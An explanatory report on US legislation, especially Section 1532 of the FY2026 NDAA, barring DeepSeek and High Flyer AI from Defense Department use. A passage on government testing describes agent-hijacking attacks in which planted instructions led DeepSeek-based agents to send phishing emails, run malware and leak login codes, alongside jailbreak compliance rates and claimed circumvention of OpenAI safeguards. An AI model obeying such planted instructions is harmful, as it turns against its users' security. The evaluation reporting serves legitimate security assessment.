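# US defense authorization provisions restricting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models

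## The case against DeepSeek and the first bills to bar it, 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which the US Congress sets policy and authorizes spending for the Defense Department. In December 2025 Congress used Section 1532 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 to bar the department and its contractors from using artificial intelligence made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or by High Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. Members of both parties had introduced separate bills against DeepSeek over much of that year, but none got out of committee.

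Congress has passed an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, and few other bills are so sure of a vote. A member can try to attach a proposal that would otherwise wait in committee, and colleagues who would never give it separate floor time are unlikely to reject the whole defense bill because of it. The model for this kind of technology ban is Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications equipment makers. It also stopped agencies from signing contracts with firms that relied on that equipment, which extended its effect well beyond government. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* compares DeepSeek to Huawei and ZTE because Chinese law can oblige a company to hand over user data even if it doesn't want to.

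### DeepSeek, High Flyer and the January 2025 release

Liang Wenfeng founded High Flyer in 2015 to trade using computer models, and founded DeepSeek in July 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, a survey of Chinese press coverage. High Flyer does not appear among DeepSeek's registered shareholders, although it is usually called the parent company. According to registration data in Exovera's profile of DeepSeek (2025), a partnership in the city of Ningbo holds 99% of the company and Liang holds the other 1%. Liang owns most of the partnership, CyberScoop reports, while High Flyer supplied at least $420 million and access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. House investigators concluded that the two firms work as one system under Liang's control. That seems fair as a description of the funding and hardware, though the legal tie is looser.

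On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, a loss of some $600 billion in market value, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). The claimed training cost of under $6 million added to the shock. That figure covered only a final training run and excluded larger earlier costs, but the alarm in Washington did not depend on the exact sum. The United States had banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since September 2022, yet a Chinese lab had come close to the American frontier, so either the controls had failed to hold it back or it had got around them.

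DeepSeek offers its models in two forms, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. With the hosted service, DeepSeek runs the model on its own computers, so whatever users enter through its app, website or programming interface goes to DeepSeek. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine the model's behavior). A user who runs the model on a machine with no internet connection sends DeepSeek nothing. American companies can also put the downloaded weights on their own servers and sell access to them, so their customers can use DeepSeek's model without any contact with DeepSeek.

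### The Defense Department's own blocks

Pentagon personnel were already using both forms. *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, gives the fullest account. Military personnel had begun downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek code to their workstations in the fall of 2024, and security teams raised no concern because they did not see the connection to China. After R1 came out, employees used the hosted chatbot from work computers for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the website late on Tuesday 28 January 2025. On Wednesday some users saw a notice that the site was off limits, but others could still reach it. Thousands of Defense Department personnel kept using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorized American platform whose founder,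 Nicolas Chaillan, said that it did not connect them directly to Chinese servers.

On 24 January, a Navy email told sailors not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity". Because of this email, many accounts say the Navy acted against DeepSeek before DISA did. A Navy spokesman disputed this, telling Stars and Stripes that the email was a reminder of standing guidance against all publicly accessible, open-source AI programs, with DeepSeek as the latest example, and referred to a memo of September 2023. The email first went to fewer than 40 people, according to TechSpot's *US Navy warns personnel against using generative AI*. The Air Force had no guidance specific to DeepSeek, and an Army memo of June 2024 discouraged outright bans on generative AI. In early 2025, the Defense Department therefore had a network block on one website and some older, general rules, but no department-wide policy on the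 model itself.

On 10 February, the Republican senators Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville and the Democrat Mark Kelly sent the Defense Department's acting chief information officer a letter with ten questions (Office of Senator Budd, 2025). Their questions included how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether those servers could have extracted sensitive information, and what the services other than the Navy were telling their staff about open-source AI. They asked for answers by 4 March. Civilian agencies also imposed restrictions. NASA barred its personnel from DeepSeek on 31 January, NBC DFW reported, and Commerce Department bureaus told staff not to download or open anything related to it, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

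### The sponsors' reasons and the evidence for them

Much of the case members of Congress made against DeepSeek comes from *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the report of a single investigation by the House Select Committee on China. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, released the report on 16 April 2025.

DeepSeek's privacy policy states that the company stores user data in China under Chinese law, so the transfer itself is not really in dispute. The committee traced the route the data takes. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, the app collects chat history, device details and the rhythm of a user's typing, and sends them through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a telecom that the US government designates a Chinese military company. Much of the traffic is unencrypted. Brown (2025), in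 *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, reported for the Associated Press that Feroot, a security research firm, had earlier found code that could send some login information to the same telecom. The committee conceded that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". What Chinese agencies do with the data is mostly inferred from their legal power to demand it, although a US official asserted in June that DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. That legal power is probably reason enough to block the hosted service on a military network, because the data would already be lost by the time the department had proof of misuse, but this argument does not apply to model weights run on an American server.

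The same senior State Department official, who spoke to Reuters anonymously, made the most serious charge, that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue. Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls* quotes the official as saying that this went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models. The distinction matters because the Chinese army can download the weights like anyone else, so its use of them does not prove that the company helped.

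Most of the public evidence concerns the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models. Procurement records of the People's Liberation Army mention DeepSeek more than 150 times, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025), and about a dozen tenders from army-affiliated organizations named its models in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* lists private Chinese companies that won army contracts for work on DeepSeek. Such contracts let the military adopt the model whether or not DeepSeek takes part. The Jerusalem Post reported that a State Department spokesperson repeated the charge of willing support in October. DeepSeek and China's defense ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use, according to DroneXL (2025). The claim of active help therefore seems to rest largely on the word of US officials,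 who may well have intelligence they cannot publish. Even if they are right, that is more a reason to avoid the company than to think its software dangerous to run, and a contractor who downloads the free weights pays DeepSeek nothing.

The Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully copied American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. An OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had circumvented safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning. Industry leaders told the committee that the employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts. CyberScoop found the complaint about copying ironic, given the lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of taking other people's work to train its own models.

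DeepSeek has partly answered this charge. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's disclosure that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so its base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied intentionally including OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", a late phase of pretraining. The denial is narrow because OpenAI's accusation concerns the deliberate extraction of reasoning outputs, which a developer could use at other stages of training. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) reports that US agencies have since extended the accusation to five more Chinese developers. Distillation may justify sanctions or lawsuits, but it does not make a model more likely to leak a user's secrets.

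The remaining reasons concern how the models behave, wherever they run. The committee made a broader claim about censorship in its press release than in its report. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses. The report, as quoted in The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025), limits that figure to topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive. This would include an analyst's question about Taiwan but not an officer's request for help with a spreadsheet.

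### What the government's own tests found

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, published better measurements. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI. It ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's service.

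In an agent hijacking test, a model carries out a task with access to tools such as email, and testers plant malicious instructions to divert it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) adds that R1 tried to send out two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. This is a hazard for a military office that lets an agent read outside documents.

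Jailbreaking is phrasing a forbidden request so that the model grants it. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But the Pentagon has more to fear from a hijacked agent than from its own staff asking how to make malware. The comparison also matters less for open-weight models in general because, as NIST observed in a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are.

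CAISI also measured political slant. According to Ticong, V3.1 went along with misleading Chinese government talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The effect is real but small in English, and it is not limited to DeepSeek. In results NIST published on a larger set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528.

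The administration's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Some findings have little to do with security, such as a comparison in which one American model cost 35% less than V3.1 at similar performance. The published summary also gives one figure for the American models together, so it does not show how gpt-oss, the only one of the four with downloadable weights, performed. DeepSeek has since replaced all three models that CAISI tested, so the 2025 security figures may not hold for its newer model, V4. V3.1 solved 55% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while V4 scored 74% in the evaluation that NIST published in 2026.

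### Does running the weights offline answer the objections?

The defense of using DeepSeek in government starts with the fact that downloaded weights on an isolated machine send nothing to China. This answers the argument about user data, and it is why Ask Sage could keep offering the model after DISA had blocked the website. The counter-argument is that the downloaded weights still contain whatever training put into the model. CAISI's results support this, because its testers found both the slant and the weakness to hijacking in copies they ran themselves. The security firm Promptfoo had reached the same view of the censorship in January, after asking DeepSeek more than a thousand questions. It concluded that party policy shows "even in the open-source model" (The Washington Times, 2025).

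How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. An offline model that summarizes manuals has no network over which to leak a password and may never be asked about Taiwan. An agent with access to email and outside documents is at greater risk, whoever owns the server. Some members of Congress also feared a deliberate backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that a developer hides in a model to be triggered later. In August 2025 a group of them asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models, according to the Office of Senator Husted (2025). The key findings that CAISI published the following month did not include a planted backdoor. The case against the weights in 2025 therefore rested on poor resistance to attack and some political slant. It was weaker than the case against the app, and it also applied to some degree to other Chinese models.

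The question mattered in practice because downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, by CAISI's count. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington research group, wrote in November that low cost and ease of modification had made Chinese open models popular with smaller American start-ups. Some of those start-ups may one day sell software to the Pentagon.

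### The bills of 2025

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the first and broadest proposal, which would bar importing any AI technology from China or exporting any to it. The bills that followed dealt with government use. On 6 February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, cited surveillance and misinformation in announcing a ban on government devices similar to the one on TikTok. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the app, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Sixteen other members cosponsored it. On 27 February, Senators Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts, both Republicans, introduced the U.S.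 Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025).

Rosen then joined Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, on a bill covering federal contractors. The U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), dated 7 May, would forbid them to use DeepSeek in carrying out a contract with any agency. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretary of Defense, could waive the ban case by case for research or for a national security objective. The bill would also require a report on the threats from Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean AI platforms. According to the Office of Senator Cassidy's *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), the sponsors' main reason was DeepSeek's legal duty to share data with Beijing.

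The contractor bill and the House bill on devices share a definition that fits the app better than the weights. It covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service from High Flyer or an entity that High Flyer owns. It is doubtful that this includes a copy of the weights on an American platform. According to the registration data, High Flyer does not own DeepSeek, so a new DeepSeek product under another name might not be covered either.

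The No Adversarial AI Act, which reached both chambers on 25 June, applies to a list instead of a single company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) records that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced it in the House with LaHood and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the Senate. The bill grew out of the Select Committee's April call for a federal procurement ban on all Chinese models, which The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI* quotes.

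The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with risks in government purchasing, 60 days to list AI that a foreign adversary produces or develops. The budget office would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. To get a product removed, its owner would have to certify that no foreign adversary made it, and the council would have to review the evidence and agree. A Chinese developer therefore could not get its product off the list by fixing security flaws. The bill's definition of a foreign adversary entity includes any company in which persons from China or another covered nation hold at least a 20 percent stake.

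The Senate text requires agency heads only to "review and consider" listed products for exclusion and removal, so an agency that considered DeepSeek and decided to keep it would arguably have complied. Agency heads can approve exceptions themselves, for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence or mission-critical functions, by giving written notice to Congress and the budget office. Two accounts describe stricter rules. The House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race* describes the bill as prohibiting agencies from acquiring or using such AI, and MeriTalk wrote that agencies would need approval from Congress and the budget office for any exception.

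As far as public trackers show, none of these five bills on government use has advanced. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* showed the Senate version still in committee in September 2026, and wtfvote.us' *No Adversarial AI Act* showed the House version there in June. The two bills on devices were also in committee that summer, and AIP's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* listed no action on the contractor bill after its introduction. All five went to committees on government oversight, homeland security or commerce, and none to the Armed Services committees, which write the NDAA.

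## How the ban became law and what it says, July to December 2025

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, S. 2296, by 26 votes to 1 on 9 July 2025 (Lewis-Burke Associates, *Defense Policy Update*, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee approved its draft, H.R. 3838, by 55 to 2 on 15 July (Bertuca, *House Armed Services Committee passes defense policy bill*, 2025). By December the final act contained a ban on DeepSeek, but it is hard to establish who proposed the ban.

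### Where the provision came from

The ban does not appear to have come from a House amendment. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838* (2025) lists the amendments that members offered in committee on 15 July, and it describes none of them as a ban on DeepSeek or on Chinese AI models. The committee did agree by voice vote to Wesley Bell's ban on contracts with online tutoring services owned in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and to Cory Mills's ban on acquiring computers and printers from a "country of concern".

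The House passed H.R. 3838 on 10 September by 231 to 196, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). Three sponsors of the stand-alone bills offered floor amendments, but on other subjects. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 3838*, Josh Gottheimer's covered NATO and Egypt's border with Gaza, and Raja Krishnamoorthi's covered Chinese medical equipment and ground robots. John Moolenaar came closest to the subject of the ban, with an amendment telling the department to prepare for advanced AI and analyze China's pursuit of it. The list omits Nos. 243 to 252, so it does not completely rule out a floor amendment on DeepSeek.

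The House also adopted two related floor amendments by voice vote. Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, proposed barring spending on information or communication technology from entities that China substantially owns or controls. This would have applied poorly to DeepSeek, because its registered owners are private and its weights are free. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, proposed an analysis of the tools available against hostile AI. The House Republican Cloakroom's summary of Nunn's amendment says China's rapid AI development "has raised concerns over the security of America's operational security".

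Section 1532 more likely came from the Senate bill, although the evidence is circumstantial. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* marks some sections of the final act as new but not Section 1532, which suggests that one of the earlier bills contained a version of it. The next two sections of the final act create a team to assess AI models and a task force on isolated test environments, and Lewis-Burke Associates found both in the Senate committee's bill. However, Lewis-Burke's summary does not mention DeepSeek, only several provisions in the Senate bill that limit purchases of certain technologies from countries of concern.

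A different proposal before the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) on 30 July, would have required AI suppliers to certify that none of the data used to develop their systems came from a Chinese military company. Suppliers would also have had to keep documents proving where the data came from. Section 1532 contains neither requirement.

Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a compromise bill, S. 1071. The House Armed Services Committee released the text, more than 3,000 pages long, on a Sunday night in December, MeriTalk reported. The House passed it 312 to 112, according to Chief Investment Officer's *US House Passes $900B Defense Bill, Tightening Controls on Investments Into China*, and the Senate approved it on 17 December. President Trump signed it the next day as Public Law 119-60, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization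 Act* (2025). Both chambers voted on the whole act, so the votes are weak evidence of support for the DeepSeek ban in particular.

The public record therefore names no sponsor for the final wording, and the closest thing to a stated rationale is what the sponsors of the stand-alone bills said about their own proposals. The drafters may have combined the contractor bill from Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen with the No Adversarial AI Act. Like the contractor bill, Section 1532 names DeepSeek and High Flyer and covers successor products, and its waiver grounds closely follow the exceptions in the No Adversarial AI Act. Its 20 percent ownership test does not seem to come from the contractor bill, which referred only to entities that High Flyer owns. The No Adversarial AI Act has a 20 percent test, but it concerns stakes held by owners from covered nations, not High Flyer's stakes in other companies.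 The threshold is common enough that the drafters could have taken it from elsewhere.

### The automatic ban on DeepSeek and High Flyer

Section 1532 contains two bans. The ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer took effect without any further decision by the Pentagon. The ban on AI from other Chinese developers, and from some companies elsewhere, applies only if the Secretary of Defense chooses to issue guidance. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the full text.

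Under the automatic ban, the Secretary "shall require the exclusion and removal of covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices within 30 days of enactment, which made the deadline 17 January 2026. "Exclusion" means the department must also keep the software off its systems in future, in addition to deleting existing copies.

The definition of "covered artificial intelligence" has two parts. The first is any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek developed. This wording avoids the two gaps in the contractor bill's definition, because it covers downloaded weights and does not depend on who owns DeepSeek. The word "successor" makes it clear that the ban covers new releases such as V4, but it probably adds little, because any model DeepSeek develops would be covered anyway.

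The other part covers AI from High Flyer, from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from any entity in which it directly or indirectly holds at least a 20 percent stake. The text sets no minimum for funding or support, so even a small investment in a start-up could bring its models under the ban. The 20 percent test therefore seems to matter mainly where High Flyer has bought shares from an earlier investor without giving the company any money. The law firm Freshfields advises that compliance requires checking a model's origins and the ownership behind it. Contractors will recognize DeepSeek's name but may have trouble finding out which other developers High Flyer has funded.

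A separate clause binds contractors directly, with the same 30-day deadline. While performing a Defense Department contract, a contractor may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department", which limits the ban to work for the department. The clause does not define "use", mention subcontractors or set a penalty. It also does not require the contractor to know that a product contains DeepSeek's model, so a firm could presumably break the rule by accident through a supplier's software.

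### The optional ban on other companies

The Secretary had a much weaker duty for AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company". Within the same 30 days, he had to "consider issuing" department-wide guidance to exclude and remove such AI where he determined that it posed a risk to national security. He could have complied by considering the guidance and not issuing it. The text does not require him to publish his reasoning or tell Congress what he decided.

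If the Secretary issues guidance on a product, contractors may not use that product for department work either. The ban on contractors would start as soon as the guidance came out, with no 30-day period to adjust. The Secretary must consider guidance by the deadline, but the text does not prevent him from issuing it later. The text is less clear on whether he must find that a particular model is risky or can make one finding about a whole company. The contractor clause refers to guidance "with respect to an artificial intelligence", which suggests he should identify the product.

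A company can fall into this category in three ways, provided that it produces or provides AI models or applications:

- It is on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines US export-control and sanctions lists, or on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies.
- It is domiciled in a covered nation, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- It is under "unmitigated foreign ownership, control, or influence" by a covered nation, as the Secretary determines under the National Industrial Security Program. That program clears private firms for classified work, and "unmitigated" means that the firm has not adopted safeguards to insulate itself from its foreign owners.

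The category is broader than "Chinese AI" because the Consolidated Screening List includes companies in many other countries. An American company with a Chinese investor could also qualify if it had no safeguards.

### Waivers

The Secretary can waive either ban case by case if a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research, as a 2002 education research law defines it;
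- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence "or other operational military activities supporting national security";
- mission-critical functions.

Some exceptions of this kind are hard to avoid, because the department could not test DeepSeek's models for weaknesses, or study how the Chinese military might use them, without running them. But the last two grounds are very broad, since much of what the armed forces do is an operational activity that supports national security. The main limits are therefore the requirements that a waiver be necessary and specific to a case.

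When he grants a waiver, the Secretary must take whatever steps he considers necessary to mitigate the risks. For a DeepSeek model, one obvious step would be to run the weights on an isolated machine. Section 1532 sets no expiry date for waivers and, unlike the No Adversarial AI Act, does not require notice to Congress of each exception, so Congress might not learn how often the Secretary grants them.

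### Summaries that overstate the ban

Several published summaries treat the optional ban as if it were automatic. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says Section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI systems from DeepSeek, High Flyer, and covered nations. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, gives a similar account and adds that no contractor may use these tools. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* extends the 30-day removal order to companies on certain lists or under foreign influence.

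The text does not support reading Section 1532 as a ban on all AI from covered nations, because there would then have been no reason to direct the Secretary to consider excluding it. A company can be covered while its AI remains lawful to use, although the terms "covered artificial intelligence company" and "covered artificial intelligence" suggest that the first must make the second. The Institute for Law & AI's statement that the act "bans certain foreign AI products like DeepSeek" is easier to defend.

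A contractor that followed the broader summaries would remove every Chinese model from its defense work. That may be a sensible precaution, given how quickly a new ban could take effect, but Section 1532 does not require it. The error in the Congressional Research Service's summary probably matters most, because the agency advises Congress, and members who relied on the summary might conclude that they had already banned the other Chinese models.

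### Five cases

The automatic ban clearly applies to the DeepSeek app on a military phone. The phone is a device of the department and the app runs AI that DeepSeek developed, so the department had to have the app removed by 17 January 2026 unless the Secretary granted a waiver. The ban does not clearly apply to a service member's own phone, because the text covers only the "systems and devices of the Department". It does not address a personal phone that its owner also uses for work email.

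A contractor breaks the rule by downloading DeepSeek's weights to a machine with no internet connection and using the model to draft a report for the Army. This is true even though DeepSeek receives no data and the Army receives only the report. The definition depends on who developed the AI, not where it runs, so it also covers DeepSeek models that American companies host on their own servers. Congress did not exempt isolated copies, so running the model offline matters only as a reason to grant a waiver.

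Section 1532 allows Alibaba's Qwen to be used for the same deliverable unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it. Alibaba very probably counts as a covered artificial intelligence company. There is a small doubt because the section doesn't define "domiciled", and Alibaba's parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou. But even a clearly covered company's models may be used until guidance comes out. The contract or the department's other security rules could still forbid Qwen.

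This difference in treatment is hard to justify on technical grounds alone. Some of the weaknesses that government testers found in DeepSeek's weights also exist in other models, so a contractor who swaps one Chinese model for another may gain little security. The best defense is that Congress had a detailed public case against DeepSeek and left the Secretary to judge the other companies.

It is unclear whether the ban covers a DeepSeek model that an American company has trained further. The text bans AI "developed by" DeepSeek and does not mention derivative models. The company can argue that it developed the new model, and that a "successor" must also come from DeepSeek or High Flyer. The department can reply that most of the new model's weights are still DeepSeek's work, so anyone who runs it is also using DeepSeek's AI.

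The department's argument seems stronger for a lightly adjusted copy, which may keep the original's slant and vulnerability to attack, and much weaker for a model that an American company built separately and trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs. The text gives no test for how much further training is enough, a problem that a 2026 proposal would address. The reverse case, in which DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by further training models from Meta and Alibaba, is somewhat easier. A court would probably regard DeepSeek as the developer of those versions, or at least as one of the developers.

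Under Section 1532, a defense contractor can use DeepSeek for unrelated commercial work, such as a consumer software product. This makes the section narrower than the Huawei rule in Section 889, which also covered contractors' other business.

The boundary is less clear when a company shares tools or code between its businesses. If engineers use DeepSeek to write a software library for commercial customers and later include it in a product for the Navy, it is debatable whether they used DeepSeek "with respect to" the Navy contract. If they finished the library before the contract began, the literal text does not seem to apply, because it bars use only during the period of performance. A similar question arises if an accounting department uses DeepSeek for all the company's invoices, including the Navy's. A cautious contractor would probably find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere, even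 in work the ban does not cover.

### The separate rule for intelligence agencies

Another provision of the same act, Section 6604, instructs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from intelligence systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the deadline for the initial standards as 60 days after enactment, or 16 February 2026.

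Section 6604 works through guidelines that the Director must write, whereas Section 1532 sets a removal deadline and binds defense contractors directly. Section 6604 also covers only DeepSeek, while Section 1532 lets the Secretary exclude AI from other companies. The key term in Section 6604 is "covered application", which resembles the language of the stand-alone bills. Depending on how the guidelines treat that term, it may fit downloaded weights less well than Section 1532's "artificial intelligence".

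The two provisions overlap because some of the largest intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department. Section 1532 also applies to those agencies, so they had to remove DeepSeek's models by the January deadline. The Central Intelligence Agency is outside the department and is subject only to Section 6604.

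## Carrying out the ban, January to December 2026

Section 1532 gave the Defense Department until 17 January 2026 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, but the department has published very little about what it did. A limited search of public sources on 6 December 2026 found no removal order under Section 1532, no guidance against other Chinese developers, no contract clause and no waiver. The ban has still applied to contractors since January, so they have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

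### What the department has published

The lack of a public record is weak evidence that the department did nothing. Section 1532 doesn't require the department to publish an order or a waiver, and an internal instruction to network administrators would have been enough to remove the software. The department has been just as quiet about other AI provisions of the same act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) noted in *The NDAA* that as of 30 June no public material showed whether the department had set up a steering committee on advanced AI, due by 1 April, and that it had no duty to announce one.

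The department had probably not written a DeepSeek contract clause by the summer, though it may have done so since. On 29 June the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, revised the part of its acquisition rules that covers supply chain security and prohibited sources, the obvious place for such a clause. It used a class deviation, a memo that changes the rules for all its contracting officers without a formal amendment. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) lists the laws that the revision puts into effect, including two earlier NDAA provisions on Chinese military companies but not Section 1532. The list in a further revision, issued in July, also omits Section 1532.

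Section 1532 does not tell the department to write a contract clause or otherwise amend its acquisition rules. Congress did include such an instruction in Section 1513 of the same act, on security standards for AI contractors, which tells the department to amend those rules "or take other similar action", according to Basumallik and colleagues. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders new guidance on buying AI in October, but that it concerned President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

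The department's existing rules on Huawei and ZTE suggest what a clause would add. Bidders must state whether they will supply banned telecommunications equipment. A contracting officer can normally rely on a "no". A bidder that answers "yes" must give details, and the officer cannot award the contract unless the office that needs the equipment advises that a waiver is in place. Contractors can also file reports on a department website, and the Defense Cyber Crime Center passes them to the contracting officer. Section 1532 sets up nothing like this. A contractor who discovers DeepSeek inside a product halfway through a Navy contract must stop using it for that contract, but the section provides no procedure for reporting the problem or requesting a waiver.

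### The order for civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies in July 2026 to exclude and remove DeepSeek's products but disclosed the order only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that China objected on the day the notice appeared.

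The order exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That wording probably includes a DeepSeek model that an American company has trained further. It is unclear whether Section 1532 covers such a model.

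Homeland Security acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The same law allows the Defense Department to issue exclusion orders for defense agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. The department has already used this power against an American company, Anthropic, excluding its Claude model from the department's supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on how the department could use it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns that exclusion.

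The December search found no Defense Department order of this kind against DeepSeek. The department may have thought one unnecessary, since Section 1532 already bars DeepSeek by name. It may also have issued one without publishing it. Homeland Security's order, dated 24 July, was not public for almost three months.

### What a contractor has to check

A contractor that never chose a Chinese model may still be using one inside software it bought. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Studying a product's answers doesn't reliably identify the model behind them, since the seller may have renamed it or trained it further. The contractor therefore has to ask the seller which model each feature runs on, who developed it and what earlier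 model it came from. It also needs the seller to promise notice before any change, because a seller that hosts the model can replace it without the customer knowing.

The next step is to trace who owns and finances each developer. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* singles out technology from companies "supported by" High Flyer or in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20 percent, and it predicts that the word "successor" will raise complex questions. It also treats the optional ban as automatic, which is a common mistake.

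The ban applies to a contractor working "under a contract with the Department". A subcontractor's agreement is usually with the main contractor, so on a literal reading the ban does not stop the subcontractor from using DeepSeek. But the department could argue that the main contractor uses whatever its subcontractors use on the job. The safest course for the main contractor is to write the ban into its subcontracts, require subcontractors to disclose the models they use, and make them pass the same terms on to their suppliers.

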